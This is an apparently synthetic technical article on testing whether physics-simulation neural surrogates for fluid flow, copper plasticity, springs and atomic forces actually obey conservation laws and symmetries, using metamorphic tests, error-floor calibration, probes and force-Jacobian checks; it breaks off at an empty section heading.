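# Checking what engineering neural surrogates learned against known physical laws

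## What neural surrogates are and what learning a law could mean

A neural surrogate is a neural network that stands in for a physical simulation, an experiment or a material law and uses fewer resources. Conventional simulation is slow. To compute the airflow around a car, a solver divides the surrounding space into small cells, works through the governing equations at every time step, and starts again for each new body shape. A surrogate does most of its computation in advance. During training, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs match a set of completed simulations. Each prediction then takes a small fraction of the solver's time. *Courant* (Kumar, Bjorgaard and colleagues, 2026) reports a speedup of orders of magnitude.

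Unlike someone training a language model on English prose, an engineer who trains a surrogate usually has the equations behind its data, because the simulator solves them. The engineer can therefore ask whether the network learned the law or only something that fits the same examples. But "learned the law" has more than one meaning, and evidence for one meaning may not be evidence for another.

### Two running examples

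When water flows through a channel past a round cylinder at moderate speed, vortices break off from alternate sides of the cylinder and drift downstream in a regular trail called a Kármán vortex street. Kumar and colleagues use a simulation of this flow at a Reynolds number (the ratio of inertial to viscous forces) of about 90, with cylinders of various sizes and positions. The state of the flow at one moment is the velocity at every point of a mesh. A common kind of surrogate takes the state w at time t and returns the state a short step later, w(t+Δt) = f(w(t)). To predict further ahead, the surrogate repeatedly takes its own output as the next input. This longer prediction is called a rollout, and an error in one step becomes part of the input to the next.

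The other example is a piece of copper under load. Strain measures how far it deforms, stress is the internal force per unit area, and a constitutive model is the rule that gives stress from strain. For copper, the rule has to include the loading history. A small stretch springs back, but a larger one leaves permanent deformation, which hardens the metal. Two bars of the same length can therefore carry quite different stresses if they were loaded differently in the past. Engineers track this history with an internal variable, an unobserved quantity that summarises it. Here the variable is the equivalent plastic strain p, a running total of permanent deformation. *Constitutive State-Space Modeling of Path-Dependent Plasticity* (Barreira, Soydan and colleagues, 2026) models copper's resistance to further yielding as 89 + 292·p^0.31 megapascals, so the yield stress rises from 89 megapascals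 in fresh copper to about 232 at a plastic strain of 0.1.

A surrogate for this material receives the strain in small increments Δε and carries a list of numbers h, its hidden state, from each increment to the next. At each increment, it maps (h, Δε) to (new h, stress). Training penalises errors in the stress but does not specify what the hidden state should contain. Barreira and colleagues generate their data from the formula above, so they know p at every step and can compare it with the hidden state.

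### Conserved quantities and symmetries

A conserved quantity is a function Q of the state that stays constant as the system evolves, so Q(w(t+Δt)) = Q(w(t)). For a unit mass on a frictionless spring of stiffness k, with position x and velocity v, the energy E = ½kx² + ½v² is conserved. In the channel, mass balances because as much water leaves as enters. The water's kinetic energy and momentum do not stay constant, because viscosity turns kinetic energy into heat and the cylinder and walls exert forces on the water. A surrogate that conserved the water's kinetic energy would therefore be wrong. For this reason, *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) requires a tester to state the conditions under which a physical relation holds before counting a violation against the network.

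A symmetry is a transformation T that turns every solution of the equations into another solution. For example, if the channel, the cylinder and the flow are all reflected in a mirror, the reflected flow also solves the equations. A surrogate respects the symmetry if it is equivariant, meaning that transforming the input transforms the output in the matching way, that is, f(Tw) = Tf(w). For a velocity field, a quarter turn moves every arrow to a new place and also turns the arrow itself (Huang and Greenberg, 2025, *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates*). If the output should not change at all, so that f(Tw) = f(w), the property is called invariance. The energy stored in a deformed metal is invariant because it cannot depend on the observer's orientation.

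### How much physics goes in

A purely data-driven surrogate learns physics only from its training examples, so nothing else keeps it from predicting impossible behaviour. Raj, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Neural-Network Framework to Learn History-Dependent Constitutive Laws*, point out that the design of ordinary recurrent networks, which use a hidden state, does not guarantee that they obey the second law of thermodynamics. Such a network could predict that a metal gives back more work over a loading cycle than the testing machine put in.

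A physics-informed neural network (PINN) has an extra term in its training loss, the number that training tries to reduce: loss = data error + λ × (equation error). The equation error measures how badly the output fails the governing differential equation at a set of sampled points, and λ sets its weight. For the spring, the equation error would be the average of (x″ + kx)², where x″ is the acceleration. Kang, Kim and Yun (2026), in *Knowledge Integration in Differentiable Models*, call this a soft constraint because it encourages consistency with the equation without enforcing it. The penalty applies only during training. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) stresses that the finished network is not guaranteed to satisfy the equation, and that the two error terms can conflict, as when a noisy measurement disagrees with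 a smooth solution. Kang and colleagues add that a PINN usually represents the solution of one particular problem, such as the motion of a spring released from a given position, and that a new starting position may require new training. Such a network has learned one solution of a law that the engineer supplied.

Built-in constraints go further and make certain violations impossible. Huang and Greenberg predict the change in water height across a basin and then subtract its average, so the total volume of water cannot change. For incompressible flow, their network outputs a potential and computes the velocity as its curl, which has zero divergence whatever the weights are, so no fluid appears or vanishes. They also build in equivariance to rotations and reflections. Training on rotated copies of the data is easier, but it gives only approximate equivariance and may fail away from the training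 examples. Kang and colleagues' hard-constrained model puts the complete equations of an electrical generator inside the trainable program and learns only the unknown physical parameters.

A built-in constraint guarantees only what the designer built in, which can be very little. A network that returned its input unchanged would conserve mass, momentum and energy perfectly. The constraint can also apply to the wrong quantity. In *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) train a network to represent an energy function and then advance the system with a numerical scheme. The scheme nearly preserves a slightly modified version of the learned energy, so the true energy can still drift.

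### Three claims

"The network learned the law" can mean any of the following.

- The outputs obey the law. Predictions conserve what the physical system conserves, respect its symmetries and satisfy its balances.
- The activations encode the law's quantities. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way from a given input to its output, and the claim is that energy, plastic strain or whatever else appears in the law can be read from them.
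- The computation uses those quantities wherever the law holds. Changing the encoded value changes the prediction as the law requires, over the whole range of conditions in which the law is valid.

Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, similarly distinguish between representing the law, using it causally, and using it across its whole domain, and they insist that none of these is the same as model accuracy. Their example is the Doppler law f = 2v/λ, which gives the frequency shift f of a radar echo from the target's speed v towards the radar and the wavelength λ. Their radar resolves speeds only up to 2.6 metres per second, so a mismatch between network and formula above that limit is hard to interpret.

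A claim that a network encodes a quantity needs to restrict how that quantity can be read from the activations. If the activations preserve the full state, a sufficiently powerful second network could compute any function of the state from them, so every quantity would count as encoded. Researchers therefore use a probe, a simple and usually linear model trained to read the quantity from the activations. A linear probe also works when the internal variables learned from data are unique only up to a linear transform, as in the framework of Raj and colleagues. We should not expect a single unit to equal plastic strain when a linear combination of several units could represent it equally well. For viscoelastic materials, the internal variables come from approximating an integral over the past, so they may not correspond to any measurable quantity.

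The mass on a spring is enough to pull the claims apart. With ω = √k, the exact step from one moment to the next is

x_new = x cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω) sin(ωΔt)

v_new = −ωx sin(ωΔt) + v cos(ωΔt)

Both lines are weighted sums of x and v, so a network with one linear layer and four weights can reproduce them. Its rollouts conserve energy, apart from rounding error, but its activations do not encode energy. The only numbers it computes are a position and a velocity, whereas energy depends on their squares and is the same for (x, v) as for (−x, −v). If the data contain both states equally often, the best linear probe can do no better than always predict the average energy.

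Adding hidden units that compute ½kx² + ½v², and connecting them to the output with weight zero, would let a probe read the energy perfectly without changing the predictions. The network would encode energy but not use it. This construction is artificial, but Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, found something similar in a network trained to predict the next state of a pendulum. Energy was plainly readable in its activations, but overwriting the value left the prediction essentially unchanged. Another network, trained on waves, barely encoded energy. Their explanation is that the next state is a smooth function of the current one, and although this function conserves energy, a network can compute it without computing the energy.

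Other tasks do require the network to use energy. The spring's largest stretch is √(2E/k), which depends only on energy, so a network that predicts it correctly from x and v must compute energy or something equivalent. But it may do so over only part of the spring's range. Suppose the training data stop at stretches of ten centimetres, while the real spring follows its law up to twenty. The network may compute energy correctly up to ten centimetres and level off beyond that. The claim that it uses energy would then be false, even though it holds on every training example. A network that uses energy can also produce outputs that violate conservation of energy. Wang and colleagues' network computes with an energy at every step, but can still let the true energy drift.

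### Why low test error settles none of them

Test error is the average difference between predictions and correct outputs on examples held back from training. It is not enough to support the claim about outputs, because an average hides the direction of the errors. If a spring surrogate makes position and velocity 0.01% too large at each step, then after ten thousand steps the swing is 2.7 times its correct width and the energy is more than seven times its correct value. Measuring the error over rollouts helps, but it isn't enough either. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) reports low rollout error alongside a large failure to conserve energy.

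The obstacle is more basic for encoding and use. The spring network with idle energy units and the one without them give the same output for every input, so no test of outputs can tell them apart. The same problem arises in ordinary trained networks. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) discusses it as the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for the fact that many models can be equally accurate while using different information. For example, a network that sorts squares from circles might use the whole outline, straight edges or corners, and its accuracy would not show which.

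Test examples also tend to come from the same range of conditions as the training examples, whereas the law usually holds more widely. Raj and colleagues note that a network can approximate a continuous function as closely as one likes in the region the data cover and still behave wrongly outside it. They therefore add terms by hand so that the stored energy of the metal they model grows without limit under extreme strain.

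### Two kinds of ground truth

Ground truth is the known correct answer used to judge a result, and for a surrogate there are two kinds. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the process that generated the data from the features that actually influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model learned the right relationship. Researchers have drawn this distinction for some years in work on attribution methods, which assign each input a share of the responsibility for an output. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued that the application should decide whether an attribution follows the model or the data-generating process.

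The ground truth about copper is that its hardening depends on plastic strain, but the ground truth about a network trained on copper data may be that its predictions depend on total strain. This can happen if every test in the training data stretches the metal further and never reverses the load. Total strain and plastic strain then rise together, so the network can predict the hardening from total strain alone. That is a shortcut, a rule that predicts well on the data at hand but differs from the law that generated them. It fails once the load reverses, because total strain falls while accumulated plastic strain cannot.

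A known law supplies the ground truth about the physical system, but it doesn't show what a network computes. Chen, Parker and Arora write in *LAWFUL* that the law provides the ground truth for evaluating a model's internal computation, which is right if they mean the standard the computation ought to meet. To find out what the network computed, they had to replace some of its activations with those from another input and observe the output, which is called activation patching. Zhang and colleagues went further and set their networks' weights by hand, so they knew in advance which inputs mattered. Without such knowledge of the network, we would mark an interpretability method wrong for correctly reporting that the copper surrogate relies on total strain, because that disagrees with the physics.

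## Choosing the laws to test and the error to allow

The first step in checking a surrogate is to list the relations that should hold for the physical system and the conditions under which each one holds. For water flowing past a cylinder, the list should include mass balance but not conservation of kinetic energy, because viscosity drains that energy. Viscosity also rules out time reversal, since the wake run backwards does not solve the equations. Shifting the whole flow sideways gives another solution in a periodic box, where whatever leaves on one side re-enters on the other, but not in a channel with fixed walls. For fresh copper, unloading retraces the loading curve only while the stress stays below 89 megapascals.

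Grid resolution also limits which laws can be tested. A relation that holds inside a fluid layer thinner than one grid cell cannot be tested on that grid.

### Tests without a correct answer

Suppose a program computes sines and we don't know the correct value of sin(1.2). We can still run it on 1.2 and on π − 1.2 and require the two outputs to agree. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It checks a relation between the outputs of several runs, so we don't need to know the correct output of any single run. This suits surrogates, because running the solver on every new test case would use up the time that the surrogate was meant to save. However, a wrong program can also satisfy the relation. For example, a program that always returned zero would pass the sine test.

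A failure can also mislead if the relation never applied. In *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, Li, Yang and colleagues therefore screen every candidate relation with six questions. They ask what physical or software fact justifies the relation, what the transformation changes and must preserve, whether the boundaries keep their meaning, whether the tester can measure the relation from the network's outputs, where the tolerance comes from, and what a violation could mean. The tester then admits the relation, keeps it only as a stress test, rejects it, or defers it until missing evidence arrives. Testing starts only after this decision. Besides a pass or a fail, the result can be that the transformed case fell outside the relation's domain or that the violation was no larger than the numerical error.

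| Candidate relation | System | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renumbering the mesh points only renumbers the outputs | Flow past a cylinder | Admit | The physical case is the same |
| Mirror reflection | Flow past a cylinder, original mesh | Stress test only | The cylinder is 7.2 mm off centre and reflected points miss the existing ones |
| Zero divergence | Flow past a cylinder | Defer | The measurement error is too large |
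| Zero divergence | Compressible flow over an airfoil | Reject | Density varies across the field by a median factor of 2.25 |
| Mirror reflection | Compressible flow over an airfoil | Reject | The air meets the wing at an angle |
| Shift by whole grid cells | Periodic box | Admit | Every position is equivalent |
| Shift by whole grid cells | Box with fixed boundary values | Reject | The shift changes the problem |

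The main network in the study was MeshGraphNets, which predicts a flow by passing information between neighbouring points of a mesh. It failed the mirror stress test in all 180 comparisons, but the mismatched mesh could have caused part of the difference. Li and colleagues therefore built an exactly symmetric mesh, on which the relation was admissible, and the network failed all 18 comparisons there too. These failures show that the network lacks exact mirror symmetry, but not how large the violation would be in ordinary use, because the new mesh had no cylinder and looked unlike the training data.

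Most plausible-sounding relations do not pass this screening. Three language models proposed 25 candidates without seeing the six questions. A panel of models then applied the questions and rejected or deferred 19 of the candidates.

### What a set of relations can miss

Li and colleagues tested which mistakes their relations could detect by planting ten faults in the cylinder-flow program. They applied three relations: renumbering, mirror reflection, and a limit on how far the divergence could exceed that of the reference data. Together, the relations detected five of the faults. The divergence check detected two faults at the boundaries and one in which the program did not convert the output back to physical units. Mirror reflection detected swapped velocity components and scrambled mesh connections, although it missed the scrambled connections in a wider version of the network and in a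 deeper one. Renumbering detected none. A later catalogue has 60 entries, but 48 of them come from altering outputs by formula rather than from running faulty networks.

The checks missed faults that share all the symmetries of the test suite. Multiplying the output by anything from 1.1 to 4 escaped every check. The mass balance check missed it because doubling a divergence-free velocity field gives another divergence-free field. Setting the sideways velocity to zero at every point also escaped every check. The renumbering check caught the same fault when it affected 99% of the points, because the partial fault depended on how the points were numbered. When the sideways velocity is zero everywhere, the numbering makes no difference, and the field also passes the mirror test because zero with its sign reversed is still zero. The list of relations therefore needs some that are different in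 kind, and a comparison with reference solutions wherever these exist.

### How much error the measurement makes by itself

A stream function ψ describes a two-dimensional flow with velocities u = ∂ψ/∂y and v = −∂ψ/∂x. Any such flow has exactly zero divergence, ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y = 0. Take ψ = sin(x)sin(2y), which gives

u = 2 sin(x)cos(2y)

v = −cos(x)sin(2y)

On a grid we know the velocities only at points a distance h apart, and we can estimate a slope by the central difference [f(x+h) − f(x−h)]/2h. For sin(x) this gives cos(x)·sin(h)/h, which falls short of the true slope by a fraction of about h²/6. In the y direction the wave is half as long and the shortfall is four times as large. The two slopes should cancel, but their errors differ, so

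measured divergence = 2 cos(x)cos(2y)·[sin(h)/h − sin(2h)/2h] ≈ h² cos(x)cos(2y)

This error peaks at 0.01 for h = 0.1 and 0.0025 for h = 0.05, even though the flow is perfect. These values are the error floor of the measurement. On the coarser grid, a tolerance of 0.001 would fail a perfect surrogate, and a measured divergence of 0.008 is not evidence that a surrogate is wrong.

The floor depends on the flow as well as on the grid. For ψ = sin(x)sin(y), a standard test flow called the Taylor–Green vortex, the two errors are equal and cancel at every h. Calibrating the test on that flow would give a floor of zero, so the calibration flow should be similar in structure to the flows the surrogate predicts.

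The error floor depends on how the divergence is computed. On a triangular mesh, Li and colleagues found an error roughly proportional to the spacing h, so halving the spacing only halves the floor, whereas it quarters the floor in the example above. Because their reference data already had a substantial measured divergence, they deferred the absolute test and checked whether the network's divergence exceeded the reference's by more than half. The excess was below 1%, but if the reference data do not conserve mass, a network can match them without conserving it either. *Divergence-Free Diffusion Models for Incompressible Fluid Flows* (2026) reports that when the divergence is computed from the field's Fourier coefficients in 32-bit arithmetic, a perfectly divergence-free flow has a computed value of about 10⁻⁶.

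Noise raises the floor further. *Input-schema identifiability limits in physics-informed surrogates for mechanics-governed flow* (2026) describes a calibration that checks for both missed and false violations. Adding a source of known strength to a divergence-free flow confirms that the estimator can detect a real violation. Adding noise to the same flow measures the false signal, which rose from 0.01 without noise to 0.03 with 2% noise and 0.12 with 10%.

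Rounding can cause a false alarm in a conservation check. In a simulation in which radiation and matter exchange energy, the matter's energy often changed by less than the last digit the computer stored, and the recorded change was exactly zero in 59% of updates. A conservation check on the surrogate then gave an imbalance about ten million times the solver's. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) attributes this to comparing a change in radiation energy that the computer could represent with a change in matter energy that it could not, so an architecture that enforced conservation would not have helped.

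When no formula gives the error floor, a tester can replace the network with an exact integrator and keep the rest of the procedure the same. Any error that remains does not come from learning. This control exposed a mistake in an early version of *Time Without Timesteps* (2026), where one program applied an external force at the end of each step and the reference applied it at the start. Both choices are valid, but the results differed by 0.8% to 10.4%, which looked just like surrogate error.

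A residual well below the floor is a reason to check a prediction for lost detail. The residual is the amount by which a field fails to satisfy its governing equations, and *NeuroForge* (Jabbary and Ghanavati, 2026) measured it for turbulent airflow around wing sections. All 200 reference fields had a nonzero residual, with a mean of 0.192, because the grid was too coarse for the thin layer of air at the surface and the check left out part of the turbulence model. A uniform wind blowing straight through the wing had a residual of exactly zero. One network's overly smooth predictions had lower residuals than the reference fields in 160 of the 200 cases. The residual was still useful for ranking predictions, with a rank correlation of 0.61 with the true error for the strongest type of network tested. Tests on real balances can add further safeguards, such as counting false alarms on true trajectories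 or smoothing both fields before comparing them.

### A diagnostic suite and what it needs

*PDECheck* (Shikhman, 2026) provides an open-source program that runs many of these checks on an existing network. It needs reference trajectories, the network's predictions, and a description of the data that gives the physical quantity in each channel, the grid spacing, the time step and the boundary conditions. The predictions can be saved files, but some checks restart the network from a new state, so the program must be able to call the network. If a check lacks something it needs, the program reports the result as "unavailable" and gives the reason. For example, it cannot check energy in a file of shallow-water simulations that contains the water's height but not its velocity. The current version also requires a uniform grid, which excludes the triangular meshes used for the cylinder.

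The suite measures the error against the reference and composition, meaning whether one prediction over 0.2 seconds agrees with two successive predictions over 0.1 seconds each. It also checks energy laws, the balance of mass, and the response to a small change in the starting state. To test these checks, Shikhman used a problem with an exact solution, in which a substance drifts and spreads along a line, and broke the predictor in four ways. The table shows rounding errors below 10⁻¹² as 0.

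| Predictor | Error against exact state | Composition error | Mass-balance error | Response error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns its input unchanged | 0.073 | 0 | 0 | 3.825 |
| Runs on a wrong clock | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.245 |
| Spreads the substance four times too fast | 0.055 | 0 | 0 | 0.986 |
| Adds substance everywhere | 0.079 | 0 | 0.038 | 0 |

Every broken predictor passes at least one check perfectly. The one with too much spreading also satisfies the energy law, which requires only that energy not rise. Its final energy is still wrong by about 1%.

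Improving a network's score on one of these checks does not always improve its forecast. Shikhman trained networks on a drifting pattern with an extra penalty on composition error. That error fell from 0.231% to 0.156%, but the error of a longer rollout rose from 0.890% to 1.025%.

The suite applies the same measurements to the reference data, which gives an error floor for each check. In simulations of a magnetised gas, the mass imbalance in one eighth of the domain was 0.0041 for the reference and 0.0039 for a convolutional network, so this check revealed no violation beyond the reference's own. Over the whole domain, the imbalance was only 0.0004 for the reference but 0.0024 for the network, which shows that the choice of region can determine whether a violation is visible.

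### Laws the architecture enforces

Some relations hold whatever the network's weights, so passing a test of them is no evidence of learning. A surrogate with a fixed time step always satisfies the composition check, because its prediction for two steps is by definition two predictions of one step. Shikhman measured a composition error of zero for such a network, though its predictions of a drifting pattern were wrong by 0.56%. Every trained version of MeshGraphNets likewise gave identical results after the mesh points were renumbered, because the network treats them alike whatever their order. Li and colleagues sensibly count that result as a check on the program, since it can reveal a bug in the code around the network but can't show whether the network learned anything about fluids.

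Other cases are less obvious. Fourier neural operators, which process a field through its component waves, passed the shift test in a periodic box with errors of around 10⁻⁷. Training rarely gets errors that small, and these networks apply the same weights at every grid point, so the architecture is almost certainly responsible. Running the test on an untrained copy with random weights can check this. If the copy passes to within rounding error, the relation should not be counted among those the network might have learned.

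The same goes for the constant water volume in Huang and Greenberg's basin model. By contrast, a law imposed only through a penalty in the training loss is still worth testing, preferably in conditions where training did not apply the penalty.

Even when a model enforces a law, the output that the user receives still needs to be checked against it. *Learning Incompressible 3D Flows from Sparse Samples* (2026) reports a correction that removes all divergence from the outputs of two existing networks. The corrected flow is exactly divergence-free when the velocity at each requested point is computed from the flow's Fourier coefficients. With ordinary interpolation between grid points, the measured divergence returned to 0.23 for one network and 0.048 for the other. Even after correction, the networks' errors were still 2.10 and 3.57 times that of the model the paper proposes.

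### Errors the network learns from its solver

A surrogate usually learns from a solver's approximation to the equations, and that approximation contains errors. In the simplest case, the equations move a pattern at constant speed without changing its shape. At one common choice of time step, the upwind scheme replaces each grid value with the average of itself and its upstream neighbour. This correctly moves the pattern by half a cell but also blurs it. A wave four cells long keeps only cos(π/4), or 71%, of its height at each step. Another scheme, Crank–Nicolson, preserves the height but moves short waves too slowly.

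Patel (2026), in *The Symbol of the Surrogate*, trained identical networks on data from each scheme, gave them one wave at a time, and measured the height and position of the output wave. Over the shorter waves, the networks trained on upwind data kept on average 0.395 of the height in one step, the same as the scheme itself. Those trained on Crank–Nicolson data kept the full height but lagged by 0.824 radians, also matching their scheme. Neural networks tend to lose fine detail anyway, so the damping alone could have come from the networks themselves, but that tendency does not explain the lag. The true motion could also be learned, since a Fourier neural operator trained on exact solutions kept 0.999 of the height and lagged by 0.001 radians.

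The exact motion conserves the average squared height of the pattern, but this quantity falls quickly in the outputs of a network trained on upwind data. A conservation test would correctly detect this violation, though the cause is blur in the training data. Ordinary test error would not reveal the problem because the held-out examples have the same blur. The tester should therefore run every check on the training data before running it on the network.

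Networks do not always inherit these flaws in full. Koehler and Thuerey (2025), in *Neural Emulator Superiority*, found surrogates that became more accurate than the solver that produced their training data. In one experiment, the solver stopped its calculations early and moved shock waves at the wrong speed. A network trained only on the smooth early part of each simulation later moved the shocks more accurately than the solver did. This is compatible with Patel's result, which came from single steps of networks trained on a broad range of wavelengths. Koehler and Thuerey found the advantage in long rollouts or on states unlike the training examples, but not on the first step from states similar to those examples.

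If a network is more accurate than the solver that produced its training data, scoring it against that solver would count the improvement as error. A physical test should therefore compare the network with an exact solution where one exists, or otherwise with a solver clearly more accurate than the one that produced the training data.

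## Testing conservation of energy, mass and momentum

We can test a conservation law over a rollout by running the surrogate from a state that was not in its training data and computing the conserved quantity Q from the predicted state at each step. We then compute Q at the same times along the reference trajectory from the same starting state. Both calculations use the physical formula for Q, not an energy function that the network has learned.

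How widely Q varies and whether it has a trend are both worth recording. Velocity Verlet, the usual scheme for advancing a simulation of atoms, makes the total energy fluctuate within a narrow band even when the forces are exact. In *EquiFiLM* (2026), which tests a learned force model, the band was about 0.18 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom wide. The mean energy drifted by only 0.004 meV per atom in one run and 0.010 in another, each lasting 1.5 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Forces that don't conserve energy produce a slope instead of a level band. If the two are hard to tell apart, halving the time step helps, because the Verlet band shrinks to about a quarter of its width while a drift caused by the forces hardly changes.

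The drift of the conserved quantity Q is worth reporting separately from the prediction error, because either can be small while the other is large. A spring surrogate that runs 1% too fast can conserve energy perfectly, yet after 50 cycles it is half a cycle ahead and puts the mass on the wrong side. In turbulence, small errors grow until the predicted eddies no longer match the reference at all. The prediction error then carries little information, but we can still check the total momentum because we know exactly what it should be.

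### Accurate rollouts that do not conserve energy

Bukowski and colleagues tested the opposite case, where the prediction error is small but the energy error is large, on a thrown ball, a pendulum and a mass on a spring. Their surrogate was a diffusion model, which generates output by removing noise from a random starting point in many small stages. It generated the change in state over 0.005 seconds, and a rollout repeated this for 200 time points. The energy spread in the table is the standard deviation of energy within a trajectory.

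| System | Mean squared rollout error | True energy spread | Predicted energy spread | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrown ball | 0.0018 | 0.000015 | 0.11 | 7,500 |
| Pendulum | 0.00034 | 0.00000063 | 0.023 | 36,000 |
| Mass on a spring | 0.0064 | 0.0000011 | 0.025 | 23,000 |

The pendulum has the smallest prediction error but the largest ratio. The ratio divides by the energy spread of an almost exact reference, so a more precise solver would make it larger without any change in the surrogate. The ratio shows that the violation is far above the error floor, but comparing the spread with the range of possible starting energies gives a better idea of how much the violation matters. That range is −9.81 to 4.5, and a spread of 0.023 is less than 0.2% of it. The rollouts last only one second, about half a swing, so they reveal little about long-term drift.

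The energy varied even though a correction after each step moved the state towards the starting value of an energy function that another network had learned. Bukowski and colleagues attribute the remaining spread to the softness of this correction and to errors that accumulate from step to step. Errors in the learned energy may also contribute. Its squared correlation with the true energy was at least 0.9999, which still allows an error of up to 1% of the standard deviation of the energies. If the starting states fill their ranges evenly, that is about 0.03 for the pendulum, slightly more than the spread in the table. Even a perfect correction towards the learned energy might therefore not have reduced the spread much.

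### Why constancy does not single out energy

A tester without the formula for the conserved quantity might try to learn it from trajectories. Bukowski and colleagues trained a network to turn each state into a single number f. The training loss penalised the squared change in f between successive time steps. A second term required f to differ between trajectories, because a constant output would otherwise be a perfect solution.

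This did not recover the energy. The squared correlation between f and the true energy was 0.711 for the thrown ball, 0.00056 for the pendulum and 0.0002 for the spring. It rose to at least 0.996 on all three systems when the researchers added a term that compared f with the true energy at the start of each trajectory. They describe these starting energies as weak supervision, but a network could learn energy from them by ordinary regression. The high correlations therefore show that the network can represent energy, but not that it learned energy from the motion.

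Constancy is too loose a requirement because many functions satisfy it. If E is constant along a trajectory, so are E², sin E and the squared difference between E and its average across trajectories. When the energies lie symmetrically around that average, this squared difference has zero correlation with energy, although it is conserved. The thrown ball also has conserved quantities that are not functions of energy, such as its horizontal velocity.

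The training loss can also come close to zero for a quantity that is not conserved. Bukowski and colleagues' spring has a stiffness of 10, so its position typically changes by about 1.6% of its usual size in the 0.005 seconds between neighbouring states. A network that returned the position would incur a penalty of only 0.00025 times the variance of its output. Yet position has no correlation with energy, because the spring has the same energy when stretched and when compressed. Comparing states far apart on the trajectory, instead of neighbouring ones, would expose this failure.

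Even with energy labels, a model may learn only part of the energy formula. In one model, f had to be a weighted sum of simple terms, including the squared angular velocity ω² and the cosine of the pendulum's angle θ. The true energy is ½ω² − 9.81 cos θ. After a short training run on 20,000 trajectories, the model relied mainly on the ω² term and missed the cosine, so it captured the kinetic energy but not the potential energy. Its squared correlation with the true energy was still 0.78, perhaps because a quadratic in the angle approximates the cosine near the bottom of the swing. With twice as many passes through the data and a million trajectories, the model recovered the cosine and its squared correlation rose to 0.9998.

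A network built as the sum of a function of velocity and a function of position scored at least 0.9999 on every system, helped by all three energies having this form. With 1% noise in the states, its score fell to about 0.987, and the unstructured network with energy labels did better on the ball and the spring. Each result comes from a single training run, so the ranking could change if the training were repeated.

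### Testing forces without a rollout

In simulations of atoms, energy conservation can be tested at a single moment. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a surrogate for quantum-mechanical calculations that predicts the forces on atoms from their positions. The simulation moves the atoms slightly according to those forces, then uses the network to compute new ones. Some networks predict the potential energy V and compute the force as its downward slope, f = −∇V. The sum of kinetic energy and V is then constant, apart from integration error. Others output the forces directly, which is two to three times faster because it skips the differentiation, but there may be no energy function whose downward slope gives those forces. *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) notes that a designer can build a direct model to be conservative. The tests below therefore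 matter most for direct models without such a constraint.

The local test uses the Jacobian J, the table of slopes Jᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ that gives the change in each force component when each coordinate changes. If f = −∇V, then Jᵢⱼ = −∂²V/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. The order of differentiation makes no difference, so Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ and the table is symmetric. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025), in *The dark side of the forces*, measure the departure from symmetry as

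λ = ‖(J − Jᵀ)/2‖ / ‖J‖

where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Conservative forces have λ = 0, and forces with no conservative part have λ = 1. A second test moves the atoms around a closed path and adds up the work the forces do. Conservative forces do no net work, because the potential energy ends where it began.

Both tests can be worked out by hand for a particle in a plane with the force

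f = (−x + ay, −y − ax)

For a = 0 this is a spring pulling towards the origin, and a adds a swirl around it. The rows of the Jacobian are (−1, a) and (−a, −1). The antisymmetric part keeps only the entries a and −a, so

λ = a√2 / √(2 + 2a²) = a/√(1 + a²)

On an anticlockwise trip around the unit circle, the spring force is perpendicular to the path and does no work. The swirl opposes the motion with constant strength a over a distance of 2π, so the total work is −2πa. With a = 0.1, λ is 0.0995 and the work is −0.63. On a clockwise trip the work is +0.63, so a particle orbiting in that direction gains energy, by a factor of about 1.87 per turn, and moves outwards.

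Test error cannot show whether a surrogate conserves energy. Suppose the true force is the plain spring. A surrogate with the swirl and one that makes the spring 10% too stiff, f = (−1.1x, −1.1y), both have an error of 10% of the true force at every point. But the stiff spring has λ = 0 and does no work around any loop, and its motion stays bounded.

However, the stiff spring conserves its own energy, not the true energy. If the particle starts at rest at a distance of 1, its true energy rises from 0.5 to 0.55 as it reaches the centre, then returns to 0.5. *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics* (Kang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the true energy changes at a rate equal to the velocity multiplied by the force error along it, so the direction of motion matters as well as the size of the error. In the paper's simulation of lithium metal touching an electrolyte,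 only the initial direction of the atoms' velocities was changed. One direction produced an 11.6% larger maximum force error but 36.1% less change in the true energy. A complete test should track the true energy along the surrogate's trajectory even when λ is zero.

Computing the full Jacobian is slow. For 30 atoms, it is a 90 × 90 table with 4,005 pairs of entries to compare. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) avoids computing it by choosing two random directions, u and v, and comparing the change in force along u when the atoms move along v with the change along v when they move along u. In the example, with u along x and v along y, the two changes are a and −a. The test needs only these two changes, regardless of the number of atoms.

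Two other tests can miss the violation. The first stretches a single bond and compares the force along it with the slope of the energy, so it checks only one direction. In the example, the force along the x axis is exactly −x, as for a perfect spring, because the swirl acts sideways. The second, a time-reversal test, runs the simulation forwards, reverses all velocities and checks whether the atoms return to where they started. The swirling particle passes because it loses on the return trip all the energy it gained on the way out. Hänseroth and Dreßler confirm that Verlet integration is reversible for any force that depends only on position, so this test can detect a network with hidden memory or random outputs but not one that breaks energy conservation.

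### How learned force models perform

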